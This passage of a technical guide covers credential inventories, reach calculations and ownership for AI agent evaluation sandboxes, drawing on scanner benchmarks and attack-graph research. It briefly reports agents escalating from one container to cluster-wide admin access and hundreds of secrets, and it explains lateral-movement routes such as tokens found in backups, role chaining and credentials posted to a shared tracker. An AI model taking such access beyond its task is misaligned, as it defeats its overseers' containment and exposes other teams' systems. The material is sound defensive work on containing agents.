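Basak and colleagues tested nine secret scanners on 818 public code repositories with 15,084 confirmed secrets. They measured precision, the share of a scanner's alerts that are real secrets, and recall, the share of real secrets that the scanner finds. Only 4,457 of the secrets were distinct, because the same secret often appeared in several files or versions. They therefore measured recall both for finding a distinct secret anywhere in its repository and for finding every exact place where it appeared.

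| Tool | Precision | Recall, distinct secrets | Recall, exact places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 86% |
| SpectralOps | under 1% | 67% | not measured |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 31% |
| Commercial X (name withheld) | 25% | 48% | 22% |
| ggshield | 19% | 46% | 23% |
| Whispers | under 1% | 38% | 1% |
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 75% | 36% | 3% |
| git-secrets | 5% | 21% | 4% |
| Repo-supervisor | 2% | 17% | not measured |

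A team can revoke a secret after finding it once, but to remove every copy that a run could read, it needs each copy's exact location, and most of the tools did badly at finding those. Low precision is also a problem. SpectralOps produced about 1.5 million alerts, far more than anyone could check.

Gitleaks' lead is probably exaggerated. Gitleaks and TruffleHog were used to find the secrets for the test collection, so a secret that both tools missed might never have entered it. The averages also combine very different results for different types of secret. TruffleHog found 98 percent of distinct database and server addresses containing secrets, but only 17 percent of passwords.

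*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested later versions of Gitleaks and TruffleHog, along with Mishra's own scanner, on ten types of credential. In the main comparison, each scanner found either every sample of a type or none, which explains why results vary so much by type. Mishra's scanner found all ten types, Gitleaks eight or nine depending on the test data, and TruffleHog six, but ten types are too few to rank the scanners with statistical confidence.

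Detection also depended on small details of the surrounding text. Gitleaks missed six types of credential when a comma or closing bracket came straight after them. TruffleHog missed AWS keys that appeared alone but found them when the matching secret was nearby. A team can easily check its own scanner by planting fake examples of each credential type it uses in the kinds of file where it expects to find them.

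Scanners perform worse on credentials that enter a program only after the source code is finished. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials from one organisation's live web applications. The best text-only scanner found 36.6 percent of them, and the best scanner of running applications found 77.8 percent. All nine missed 27 credentials (13.9 percent), which only manual analysis uncovered. The exact percentages may not carry over to other organisations, because Gorijala studied only one and developed one of the tested tools. Evaluation harnesses also insert keys at start-up, so it is worth searching an idle sandbox as well as the source files.

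Language models may reduce the false alarms because they can take account of context. *Argus* (2025) describes a system of several model-based agents that examine a suspected secret, the file around it and references to it elsewhere in the project. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) reports a precision of 99.8 percent, against 91.6 percent for the existing tool CredSweeper. Both figures are far higher than any in the table, which suggests that precision depends heavily on the choice of test data. A team that uses a model hosted by another company would be sending that company the secrets it is looking for.

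### Estimating how many credentials the searches missed

Capture-recapture is a method for counting a population that nobody can see all at once. Ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many animals in a second catch are marked. Researchers have also used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects software inspectors missed, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026).

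The coding evaluation has too few credentials for this, so suppose that the organisation searches its whole evaluation platform. One search finds 30 credentials and another finds 24, with 18 in common. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36. The first search found 18 of the 24 credentials in the second, or 75 percent. If it also found 75 percent of all the credentials that exist, the total is 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40, so about four remain unseen. The general formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, is

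N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each search and m is the number found by both.

With such small numbers, the result is uncertain even if the method's assumptions hold. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) works through Chapman's version of the estimate, which corrects a bias in small samples. For these searches, it gives (31 × 25) / 19 − 1 = 39.8. The variance is (31 × 25 × 12 × 6) / (19² × 20) = 7.7, so the standard error is about 2.8 and the 95 percent interval is roughly 34 to 45. Since the searches have already found 36 credentials, between zero and nine are plausibly still missing.

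*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Lincoln-Petersen estimate: the population does not change between searches, every member has the same chance of being found, the searches are independent, and nobody makes mistakes in matching the two lists. Running both searches on the same day satisfies the first assumption, but the other three are harder to satisfy.

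Independence means that a credential found by one search is neither more nor less likely to turn up in the other. When the same items are easy for both searches to find, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives an example from medicine, where the hospital doctor who records a diagnosis is often also responsible for reporting it to a disease register. Credential searches probably have a similar problem, because a well-managed key appears in both the configuration files and the platform's export, while a forgotten one may appear in neither. If the true total were 50, independent searches would share about 14 credentials (30 × 24 / 50 = 14.4). If the overlap rose to 18 because both searches tended to find the well-managed keys, the formula would still give 40, and the team would underestimate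 the number missing by ten.

The estimate comes out too high, rather than too low, when an item in one list is less likely to be in the other. Some teams replace keys in configuration files with roles that the cloud provider manages. Each credential then tends to appear in only one of the two searches, which shrinks the overlap.

The estimate is also lower when some credentials are harder to find than others, and this problem is severe with scanners. If two scanners both lack a rule for a certain type of token, neither will find any, and the estimate will still be 40 whether the platform contains ten such tokens or a thousand.

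False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If six of the 30 finds in the first search were dummy strings that the second search did not report, the correct estimate would be 24 × 24 / 18 = 32. Missing a match between the two lists also raises the estimate. If the team recognised only 15 of the 18 matches, it would get 30 × 24 / 15 = 48. The team should therefore remove false alarms and match its records carefully before calculating the estimate.

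Two lists alone can't show whether they depend on each other, so a third search helps, and it should be of a different kind. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from AI agents' logs. With two logs of similar kinds, the 95 percent interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 test runs. Adding a record of the system's final state raised that to 269. These figures exclude another 23 runs that had problems with their records, and all the tests used one experimental system. Even so, the results suggest that comparing the declared files with the inside of a sandbox is better than running two scanners on the same files. Theodoro also found that the estimates could fail without any sign in the output.

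An estimate of 40 is therefore good evidence that the search is unfinished, but more than four credentials could remain. The estimate is probably too low for most evaluation teams, because every search tends to miss forgotten credentials.

### What to record about each find

Each credential the team finds needs its own record in the inventory, with an identifier that points to the credential without revealing it. Many platforms give every key a public ID, and for a password the team can use the service and account name. The record should never contain the secret, part of it or a hash, which is a fixed-length code computed from the secret. Someone who obtains the hash of a weak password can try guesses until one produces the same code.

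StepSecurity follows the same rule. Because its product keeps no hash, it can't tell when two machines hold the same credential, so it counts the credential twice. It also counts files separately from the credentials inside them, since one AWS file may contain several. An evaluation team can avoid most double counting by identifying each credential by its issuer's public ID and listing every copy under "location" in a single record.

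The next fields are the type of credential, the issuer, the identity it proves and its permissions. The team should copy the permissions from the platform instead of relying on a label. "Location" lists every place a copy is stored. "Origin" records how a run gained access to the credential: supplied, found, issued on request, created by the agent or left by an earlier run. The remaining fields are the owner, the issue and expiry times, and the runs that use the credential. If a credential has no expiry time, the team should write that in the record, because an empty field could also mean that nobody checked.

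The table shows these fields for the 200-run example, with invented names and dates. In this example, the team runs each sandbox in its own pod on a Kubernetes cluster, and the inside search found the default credential there.

| Field | Model API key | Mirror token | Tracker password | Cluster token | Open bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | model-key-07 | mirror-token-12 | tracker/test-user | cluster/evals/default | bucket/tasks/anonymous |
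| Type | API key | Bearer token | Password | Bearer token | None |
| Issuer | Model provider | Package mirror | Issue tracker | Kubernetes cluster | None |
| Identity | Team's customer account | Evaluation service account | Test user | Default service account | Anonymous |
| Permissions | Call models | Read packages | Read and write bug reports | Not yet checked | Read task files |
| Location | Harness | Every sandbox | Every sandbox | Mounted file in every sandbox | Cloud storage |
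| Origin | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied by default | Open to any caller |
| Owner | Not yet named | Not yet named | Not yet named | Not yet named | Not yet named |
| Issued | 2 February 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | When each pod starts | Not applicable |
| Expires | No expiry set | No expiry set | No expiry set | 60 seconds after the pod's deletion time | Access has no end date |
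| Runs | All 200 | All 200 | All 200 | All 200, one token each | All 200 |

Some records have to describe a rule, as the one for the cluster token does. Every pod receives its own token, but all the tokens belong to the same service account and have the same permissions, so one record can cover all 200. Kubernetes revokes each token 60 seconds after the pod's scheduled deletion time. The record should state that this revocation depends on the pod being deleted, which won't happen if an interrupted clean-up leaves it running.

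The "not yet checked" entry for the cluster token's permissions is the most urgent gap in the table. Until an administrator looks up the default service account's grants, the team doesn't know whether the token would let an agent do nothing or control other teams' containers. The completed inventory will show where every credential is, so the team has to store the inventory where no run can read it.

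## Working out what each credential leads to

A flat list of credentials understates a run's access, because each credential opens a data source that may contain credentials for further sources. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code in a single container to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) mapped which machines' administrator accounts had privileges on which other machines in a network. The machines best placed to spread an intrusion often looked unremarkable individually and were dangerous only because of their connections.

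To work out what a run can access, a team needs to know which data sources each credential opens and which credentials each source contains. The inventory already covers the credentials, so the team next needs to list the data sources.

### Listing the data sources

Mounted sources are file systems that appear inside the sandbox, and the search of an idle sandbox will already have found them.

Network sources are services the sandbox can connect to. The team can test for these from the idle sandbox and compare the results with the network configuration, because the test would miss any service that was down. A service belongs on the list even if the run has no credential for it, since an agent may find one later.

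The agent can reach other sources through its tools. These tools often run in the harness, so a search of the sandbox will not reveal what they can read. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, lists document stores, code repositories, email, chat and note-taking programs as places where an agent's tools may find credentials. The team should record everything the tool's account can read, which may be a whole mailbox even if the task involves one message. In the coding evaluation, old tickets on the issue tracker may include pasted logs that still contain a password.

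A sandbox with no internet connection may still get outside data through a shared service. A package mirror, for example, typically downloads any package it lacks from a public registry. OpenAI concluded that cutting off direct internet access had not been enough, because shared services could provide "transitive paths" out of the environment. It now prohibits both direct and transitive internet access for high-risk workloads. The team should therefore record where each shared service can connect as well as what it contains.

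The record for each source also needs to state its sensitivity level, whether the run can write to it, and who else can read it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) offers a model for this record, which labels each tool by location (local, external or physical), action (read, write or execute), sensitivity (low, moderate or high), integrity (trusted or unfiltered) and privacy (general or personal).

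| Data source | How the run gets to it | Sensitivity | Can the run write to it? | Who else can read it | Where it can connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Network, with a token | Low | No | Other teams' software builds | Public registries |
| Issue tracker | Network, with a password | Low | Yes | All 200 runs | Mail server |
| Bucket of task files | Network, no login | Moderate | No | Anyone on the network | Nowhere |
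| Model provider's API | Harness, with a key | Moderate | Yes, by sending prompts | The provider | Not known |

Write access matters most when others can read the same source, because a run can then pass them a credential or an instruction. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends drawing two graphs, one showing who has delegated authority to whom and the other showing where information comes from and can go. A tool belongs in both, since an agent needs permission to use it and may receive untrusted text from it. On the tracker, for example, the test user's permissions show that an agent may post a comment, but not that 199 other runs may read it.

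### The reach calculation

A run's reach is all the credentials and data it can get to, directly or through what it finds on the way. The team can calculate it in four steps:

1. Begin with the credentials supplied to the run, and include "anonymous" as an identity.
2. Add every data source that these open.
3. Add every credential that those sources contain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

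In symbols,

Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ K(S(Cₙ))

where Cₙ is the set of credentials after n rounds, S(Cₙ) is the set of sources they open, and K gives the credentials inside those sources. The calculation ends when Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ.

Suppose the team in the example has turned off the default cluster token, so each run again holds three credentials. The team then searches the mirror and finds an old backup containing a deploy token, which an automated system once used to release software. The token gives access to a secret store with 50 secrets.

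| Round | Sources added | Credentials added | Total credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | API key, mirror token, tracker password | 3 |
| 1 | Model provider's API, mirror, tracker, bucket | Deploy token | 4 |
| 2 | Secret store | 50 secrets | 54 |

The reach is at least 54 credentials, and may be higher because the team has not yet searched what the 50 secrets open. The mirror's "low" sensitivity rating was also wrong. A source should be rated at least as sensitive as the most sensitive thing it leads to, so the mirror needs the same rating as the secret store.

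Removing the backup brings the reach back to 3. The team should also revoke the deploy token, in case an earlier run copied it. OpenAI's agents followed a similar chain from one worker machine to 956 secrets.

A credential is useful only if the run can connect to the service that accepts it. If the network blocks the secret store, the deploy token adds one credential to the run's reach instead of 51. But some credentials change what a run can connect to. Agents at Hugging Face used credentials for the company's private network to get to code repositories that network restrictions had protected. The team therefore has to recheck what the run can connect to in every round.

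### Why the calculation stops

The calculation must end, because no round removes a credential and only a finite number exist. Every round except the last adds at least one, so a calculation that starts with at least one credential and ends with N takes at most N rounds.

A signing key would break this rule if the team counted individual tokens, because anyone with the key can make as many as they like. The team should instead count the identities that the key can prove. Similarly, a service with open registration should get one entry for the ability to create accounts.

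The method comes from research on attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take through a network. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik's 2002 paper *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* describes an algorithm that starts with the initial facts, such as an intruder's account on one machine. It applies every attack whose preconditions hold, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until it finds no new facts.

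This works because of an assumption called monotonicity, that an intruder never loses access already gained. The order of the steps then doesn't matter, which greatly reduces the computation. Ammann and colleagues cite an earlier tool that tracked every possible state of a network. It took two hours to analyse five machines and eight attacks, and its graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Their own method would need at most 229 nodes for the same problem. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) later used a related method to produce graphs for networks of 1,000 machines on an ordinary computer of the time. Computing power is therefore unlikely to stop an evaluation team from working out what each credential leads to.

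Monotonicity, the assumption that an agent never loses access it has gained, doesn't strictly hold for credentials, because tokens expire and owners revoke them. If an agent finds two tokens that are never valid at the same time, the calculation still combines them and overstates what the agent can reach. Overstating reach is usually safer than understating it, and the team can limit the overstatement by excluding any credential that will have expired before the first run starts.

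### Choosing what to remove

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) applied the same idea to the accounts and machines of large organisations. Their paper, *Heat-ray*, coined the term "identity snowball" for an attack in which an intruder takes over a machine, uses the identities of people logged in there to take over other machines, and repeats the process. In an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, they found that an intruder who controlled almost any one machine could have gone on to control many others.

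Their system, Heat-ray, looks for a small number of changes that would break many paths at once, such as removing an outdated privilege. An administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the system learns which kinds of change are acceptable. After a few hours of an administrator's time, the selected changes cut the number of machines from which an intruder could launch a large-scale snowball by 96 percent. The result comes from only one organisation because the data needed for such a study would also show an intruder where to go.

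Heat-ray outperformed methods that judged each change only by its immediate surroundings. In the coding evaluation, for example, someone who ranked sources by the number of credentials in them would start with the secret store, which has 50, and might never get to the backup, which has one. But deleting the backup puts 51 credentials out of the run's reach without affecting the store's legitimate users.

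Much of the access along these paths may be unnecessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of several clouds in which identities used only 1 percent of their permissions, and another analysis in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. These figures suggest that teams can often remove permissions without disrupting anyone's work, but some unused permissions exist for emergencies, so a team should ask the owner first.

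### Permissions that lead to other permissions

In a cloud account, an agent can gain access without finding a stored credential. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, cite the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed the records of more than 100 million customers. The intruder controlled a cloud machine whose role was allowed to take on a second role that could read the stored data. Step 3 of the calculation should therefore add every identity a credential can take on, as well as every credential it can read.

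Hu and colleagues reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and found 219 patterns by which permissions can pass from one identity to another. The patterns fall into five categories: requesting more permissions, having another service grant them, joining a group that has them, running code under another identity, and creating or resetting another identity's credentials. Their analyser follows permissions along these routes until nothing changes, and it stops for the same reason as the reach calculation.

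They compared it with three existing analysers on configurations that all contained at least one way to gain unauthorised permissions.

| Analyser | Missed, 500 synthetic cases | Missed, 31 public cases | Missed, 2 real company cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 2 |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 2 |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 2 |
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The real cases required five or more steps, and the older tools either recognised a fixed set of known patterns or followed only one kind of link. TAC's perfect score calls for some caution because Hu and colleagues created the synthetic cases with a language model that worked partly from the same AWS documentation as their patterns, and because there were only two real cases. The other tools' failures still show that a clean report from a widely used analyser does not rule out a path.

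These analysers also need the full configuration, which an outside evaluation partner may not want to share. Hu and colleagues built a version that works from partial information and asks the account's owner a limited number of questions, which the owner may decline to answer. With a limit of 100 questions, it still missed 27 percent of the synthetic cases.

Even a perfect analyser covers only one cloud provider's credentials, so the team would still need to add its results to the reach calculation.

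### Runs that can influence one another

So far the calculation covers a single run, but an agent can also benefit from another agent's access. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read, or if the two can communicate directly. An agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can influence. The organisation sets a threshold for how serious a potential influence must be to count.

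In the coding evaluation, all 200 runs share the tracker, so there are 200 × 199 = 39,800 links from one run to another. Suppose one of the 40 tasks needs an extra credential for a customer database. Only the five runs that attempt this task would receive it, but an agent in one of them could post it on the tracker, where the other 195 runs could read it. Giving each run its own empty copy of the tracker would remove all 39,800 links.

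Parisel's graph shows where influence is possible, whether or not it has occurred. For example, a run that finishes before a message appears can't use that message, and most agents may never look for one. Parisel therefore treats the graph as a screening method to help people decide which connections to examine.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that when an agent delegates work to another, and each delegation can only narrow the permissions and risk budget, the possible damage never increases further down the chain. This guarantee is useful for authority that agents deliberately pass to one another, but it does not cover a credential that a sub-agent finds in a backup or on a shared tracker, because no agent delegated that credential to it.

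### Assuming that services have unknown flaws

A serious objection to the reach calculation is that it relies on recorded permissions, while an agent may exploit a flaw that nobody has recorded. OpenAI's mirror gave agents an administrator token that no list of permissions would have predicted, so even a careful calculation made the day before would have been wrong.

The team can respond with a second calculation that assumes an agent has taken over every service the run can connect to. The calculation adds everything those services can read and every service they can connect to, then repeats this step until nothing new appears. OpenAI's new design for its research environment similarly assumes that any individual workload, service or machine may be compromised.

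For the coding evaluation, suppose that the mirror holds a signing key, a database password and a storage key, and that the tracker holds a database password and a mail account. None of these five credentials leads to any others. The sandbox and the mirror can connect to the secret store, but the tracker cannot.

| State of the evaluation | Reach from recorded permissions | Reach with assumed takeover |
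|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 54 | 59 |
| Backup removed | 3 | 58 |
| Backup removed, sandbox cut off from the secret store | 3 | 58 |
| Backup removed, sandbox and mirror both cut off from the store | 3 | 8 |

Removing the backup solves the problem if we consider only recorded permissions. If we assume takeover, removing it hardly matters, because an agent that controls the secret store doesn't need the deploy token. Cutting the sandbox's connection to the store doesn't help either while the mirror can still connect to it. The reach falls to 8 only when both connections are removed.

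The team also has to decide where this calculation ends. The mirror can connect to public registries, and the result would be meaningless if the team assumed that an agent could take over every service on the internet. The figures above cover only the organisation's own services. That limit is practical, but the same limit at OpenAI would have left out Hugging Face, so any outside connection should appear as a separate warning next to the total.

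### The cost in false alarms

Assuming the worst produces many warnings about things that will never happen. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, give rare evidence of how many. They set up 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations, had two teams of security specialists attack them for two days, and compared the results with the predictions of MulVAL, the attack-graph tool on which Ou and colleagues had built their method.

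| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers gained full control | Attackers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The attackers took full control of 29 percent of the machines MulVAL had classed as impossible to control, but only 8 percent of those it had classed as possible. Poor input was a large part of the problem, because the vulnerability scanner that supplied MulVAL's data had missed the flaws the attackers used on all 34 of the "impossible" machines. When Sommestad and Sandström added those flaws by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted only seven more, mainly because it treated a network attack as giving an intruder only an ordinary user's privileges.

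With the missing flaws added and a worst-case reading of the results, MulVAL would have caught all 40 compromised machines, but it would also have flagged the vast majority of the other 159. That is little better than flagging every machine, in which case about one warning in five would be correct.

Some of those apparent false alarms may have been real weaknesses that the attackers did not have time to find. Both teams also used only publicly known attacks, whereas OpenAI's agents found new flaws and kept working for weeks. Warnings based on assumed takeover are probably correct more often for capable agents than they were for these attackers, but nobody has measured the difference.

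The warnings can be more useful if the team assumes that only one system is taken over at a time. With the backup removed, an attacker who takes over only the mirror can reach 6 credentials, compared with 5 for the tracker and 53 for the secret store, so the store's connection to the sandbox deserves attention first. But this approach misses attacks that require two takeovers in a row.

Another way is to weight each possibility by its likelihood. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) defines blast radius as the total importance of the services exposed by a compromise, and gives a simple and an exact way to calculate its expected value. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of finding the backup and, independently, a 10 percent chance of exploiting a flaw in the secret store. Either would expose the 50 secrets. The simple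 method adds the two chances, giving an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10 secrets. The exact method uses the chance that at least one happens, 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, which gives 9.5.

The simple method never underestimates, and it is accurate when the chances are small. But if both chances were 60 percent, it would predict the loss of 60 secrets from a store of 50, while the exact answer would be 42. Persistent agents and thousands of runs can push the chances that high, so an evaluation team should use the exact form. The chances are still guesses, because the model does not estimate them.

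Taipale and Lainio also studied how to divide services into groups that do not trust one another's credentials. In a simulation with invented risks, this reduced the expected impact by up to 36 percent compared with a single group. But the division works only if the service that issues the credentials is divided too. If the mirror and the secret store both accept tokens from the same login service, anyone who steals its signing key can get into both, even if the network keeps them apart. The inventory should therefore record which issuers each data source accepts, so the team can include their signing keys in the calculation.

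## Naming an owner for every credential and data source

Every entry in the owner column of the coding evaluation's inventory is still "Not yet named". Each owner needs to be someone who can shut off the credential or data source at any hour and who knows when to do so. Finding these people takes longer than copying names from an organisation chart.

### What an owner must be able to do

The owner of a credential or data source has to justify the access, narrow it, revoke it at any hour and respond to alerts about it.

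A justification for a credential is useful only if it is specific enough to rule out some permissions. "The agents install libraries from the mirror" justifies only read access, while "The agents need the mirror" could justify almost any permission, including the right to publish packages. If an owner can't give a reason as specific as the first, the run probably doesn't need the credential.

Narrowing access means removing some permissions, or some of the places where a credential works, without ending the access. For example, the owner of the open bucket could restrict it to the evaluation's own network. NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It advises limiting an agent's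 access to what its intended tasks require.

To revoke a credential at any hour, its owner needs administrator rights on the service, a deputy for nights and holidays, and written steps that somebody has tried. The agencies recommend mechanisms to block or stop agent activity quickly, and drills to practise using them. SANS, a security training organisation, advises companies to rotate every credential to a timeline they have tested.

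A drill can uncover delays that staff don't cause. Suppose the mirror token's owner takes 10 minutes to respond and 5 to disable the token, but the mirror caches successful logins for 30 minutes. An agent would keep its access for up to 45 minutes, long enough to run 135 commands at three a minute. A faster owner could save at most 15 minutes, so the team should shorten the cache time first.

To answer an alert, the owner has to know what normal use looks like. After June's alert, OpenAI staff found the source of the activity and let the evaluation continue, but someone who knew what the evaluation was supposed to do on the mirror might have judged it differently. During SANS's debrief on the incident, somebody asked who had been monitoring the evaluation environment, and nobody on the call answered.

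### When owners disagree

The credential's owner, the data source's owner and the person who launches the run are often three different people. In the coding evaluation, Tom launches the runs. The team has turned off the default cluster token, which leaves four entries.

| Entry | Credential's owner | Data source's owner | Emergency action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Amina, evaluation platform | Model provider | Revoke the key |
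| Mirror token | Amina, evaluation platform | Jonas, build systems | Disable the service account |
| Tracker password | Amina, evaluation platform | Mei, support tools | Lock the test user |
| Open bucket | No credential | Luis, storage | Require a login |

The bucket has no credential for Amina to revoke, so only Luis can close it. The public internet is even harder to cover, because people in the organisation can own only the connection to it. The three agencies recommend a strict list of permitted destinations where possible and a monitored gateway for any network access that agents need. That gateway should have an owner too.

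Suppose Mei notices strange comments on the tracker one night and wants to lock the test user, but Tom has 30 runs left and a deadline in the morning. A sensible rule is that any of the three people can stop access immediately, without the others' consent. Restoring or widening access requires the agreement of the data source's owner, who knows what else the source contains. Tom may ask for less access than the owners offer, but he can't give his runs more.

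This rule lets the most cautious person stop the work, so a nervous owner could waste a lot of other people's time. In an evaluation that delay is usually acceptable, because Tom can repeat 30 runs but nobody can undo a leak. If stops become too frequent, a manager can decide in advance which signs justify one, but shouldn't overrule a stop while it is in force. The agencies' practices also include verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work.

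Disagreements can also arise over who approves a new credential or retires an old one. In *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, Infosys, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, proposes a life cycle for agent identities with a named owner for every decision from registration to retirement. It also notes that incident responders can't revoke authority until they locate it.

### One identity per run or one for all

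When 200 runs share an identity, the owner can't investigate or stop one of them without affecting the rest. Suppose 80 runs have finished, 20 are active and 100 are waiting when one of the active runs does something suspicious. The owner may hesitate to revoke the shared mirror token, because doing so interrupts the other 19 active runs and prevents the 100 waiting runs from starting. With one identity per run, the owner can stop the suspicious run and leave the others alone.

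Interrupted runs can also distort the results. If the agent would have solved 60 percent of its tasks and the team counts 20 interrupted runs as failures, the measured success rate falls to 54 percent.

Separate identities are less convenient when the same fault affects every run. If all 200 tokens had write access by mistake, the owner would have to revoke each one separately. The identities therefore need a common label, such as the evaluation's name, so that the owner can disable them all with one command.

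NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post based partly on public comments, argues that agents need unique identifiers and credentials tied to the user or system that operates them. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, also treats agents as "first-class identities". In the coding evaluation, each identity should be traceable to a run and, through the run's record, to Tom.

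Even then, a log entry shows only whose credential someone used. If run 57 posts its mirror token on the tracker and run 112 uses it, the mirror's log will attribute those requests to run 57. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), a protocol in which the caller must also prove that it holds a matching private key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. But if run 57 can read its private key, it can post that too, so the owner should compare the mirror's log with each sandbox's network records before deciding which run made a request.

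The model API key can stay shared, as long as the harness records which run made each request. That leaves 200 identities with credentials at two services, or 400 credentials. If an engineer needs five minutes to create, record and later remove each one, the evaluation requires about 33 hours of clerical work, and many teams would share a password instead.

### Issuing identities automatically

Workload identity systems remove most of this work. A workload is a running program, and these systems give it an identity based on what the platform already knows about it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, list one such system, SPIFFE, as a possible way to identify agents. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to workloads, and SPIRE is software that implements it. In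 the example, SPIRE would work as follows:

1. A program in the sandbox asks a SPIRE component on the same machine for an identity. It presents no password.
2. The component asks the operating system and the cluster about the program, including which container it is in and which service account it has.
3. SPIRE compares the answers with rules that the team registered earlier.
4. If a rule matches, the program receives a short-lived certificate or token with a name such as "evals/coding/run-057".
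5. SPIRE replaces the certificate before it expires, for as long as the rule still matches.

Nobody has to put a secret in the sandbox beforehand. But a rule that matches only the service account will give all 200 runs the same name, so the rule also has to match something unique to each run, such as its pod name.

With cloud roles, by contrast, the harness asks the cloud provider for a separate, named session of one role for each run. The provider returns temporary credentials and records the session name in its logs. On a Kubernetes cluster, all the pods' tokens may belong to one service account, so the runs can be distinguished in a log that records the pod's name but not in one that records only the account.

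| System | What the team sets up once | What distinguishes a run | How to stop one run's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Matching rule and naming pattern | Name in the certificate | Have each service reject the name |
| Cloud role | Role and its permissions | Session name | Add a rule that denies the session |
| Cluster service account | Account and its permissions | Pod name in the token | Delete the pod |

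Runs with separate identities can still share the same permissions. If five of the 200 runs need a customer database, those five need their own role, because adding the database to the common role would open it to the other 195.

An owner should approve the rule once and then see only the exceptions, rather than approve every identity the rule produces. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests begin to click "allow" without reading them, and sending Amina 200 requests for one evaluation would likely teach her this habit.

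Some services don't accept identities from any of these systems; the issue tracker, for example, may require a user account with a password. If it supports SCIM, a standard for creating, changing and removing accounts automatically, the harness can create a user before each run and remove it afterwards. But many trackers charge for each user. If only 20 runs are active at a time, the team could keep 20 test accounts and reuse them. It would then have to change each account's password and end its open sessions between runs, and use the harness's schedule to work out which run had an account at a given time.

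The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a common login standard, told NIST that people and agents expect finer control than current access systems are set up to provide. A team should therefore test whether its own services accept a separate identity for each run before promising one.

Automation can also produce orphans, which are accounts or credentials with no owner. If each run creates one identity and clean-up fails independently in 1 percent of runs, the chance that at least one identity remains after 200 runs is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Two leftover test users may go unnoticed among thousands of accounts.

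### How ownership fails

People's names remain on the inventory after they leave their jobs. Suppose each employee has a 20 percent chance of leaving or changing roles in any year. After two years, 36 percent of credentials with a single owner will have lost that owner. If each credential has two owners who leave independently, 13 percent will have lost both. Departures are often connected, though, because a reorganisation can move a whole team at once. Transferring credentials should therefore be part of the leaving process and happen before the owner loses access to the relevant systems.

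Listing a team instead of a person avoids some of this, but it can hide that nobody responds to alerts. An alert sent to "Evaluation Infrastructure" may arrive in a mailbox that each of its eight members assumes another is reading. A team can be a good owner if it has a rota that always puts one person on duty. The easiest way to check whether someone responds outside working hours is to send a test alert on a Sunday.

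A borrowed personal token is harder to spot because it already has someone's name on it. Suppose an engineer can't get the mirror's service account to work and pastes a personal token into the setup script. All 200 runs can now do whatever the engineer can do, which may include publishing packages. Their actions will appear in the mirror's logs under the engineer's name, and revoking the token will interrupt the engineer's own work. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own credentials, and warns that this lets an agent impersonate them. To catch borrowed tokens, the inventory needs to record who approved each credential for the evaluation as well as whose name is on it.

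People also end up using test accounts in production. Someone in customer support might discover that the tracker's test user can read every bug report, then use its password for a nightly summary. When Amina removes the account after the last run, the summary stops. AWS recommends using dedicated credentials for security tests and replacing them after each round of testing. That schedule would reveal the shared password early, because the nightly job would fail at the first replacement.

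*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that gives a new purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions because this is the quickest way to connect it. Over two weeks, the agent places orders outside company policy and changes suppliers' bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, and its scattered records make it hard for investigators to establish what happened. An evaluation team under time pressure could easily take the same shortcut.

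### Disabling what nobody owns

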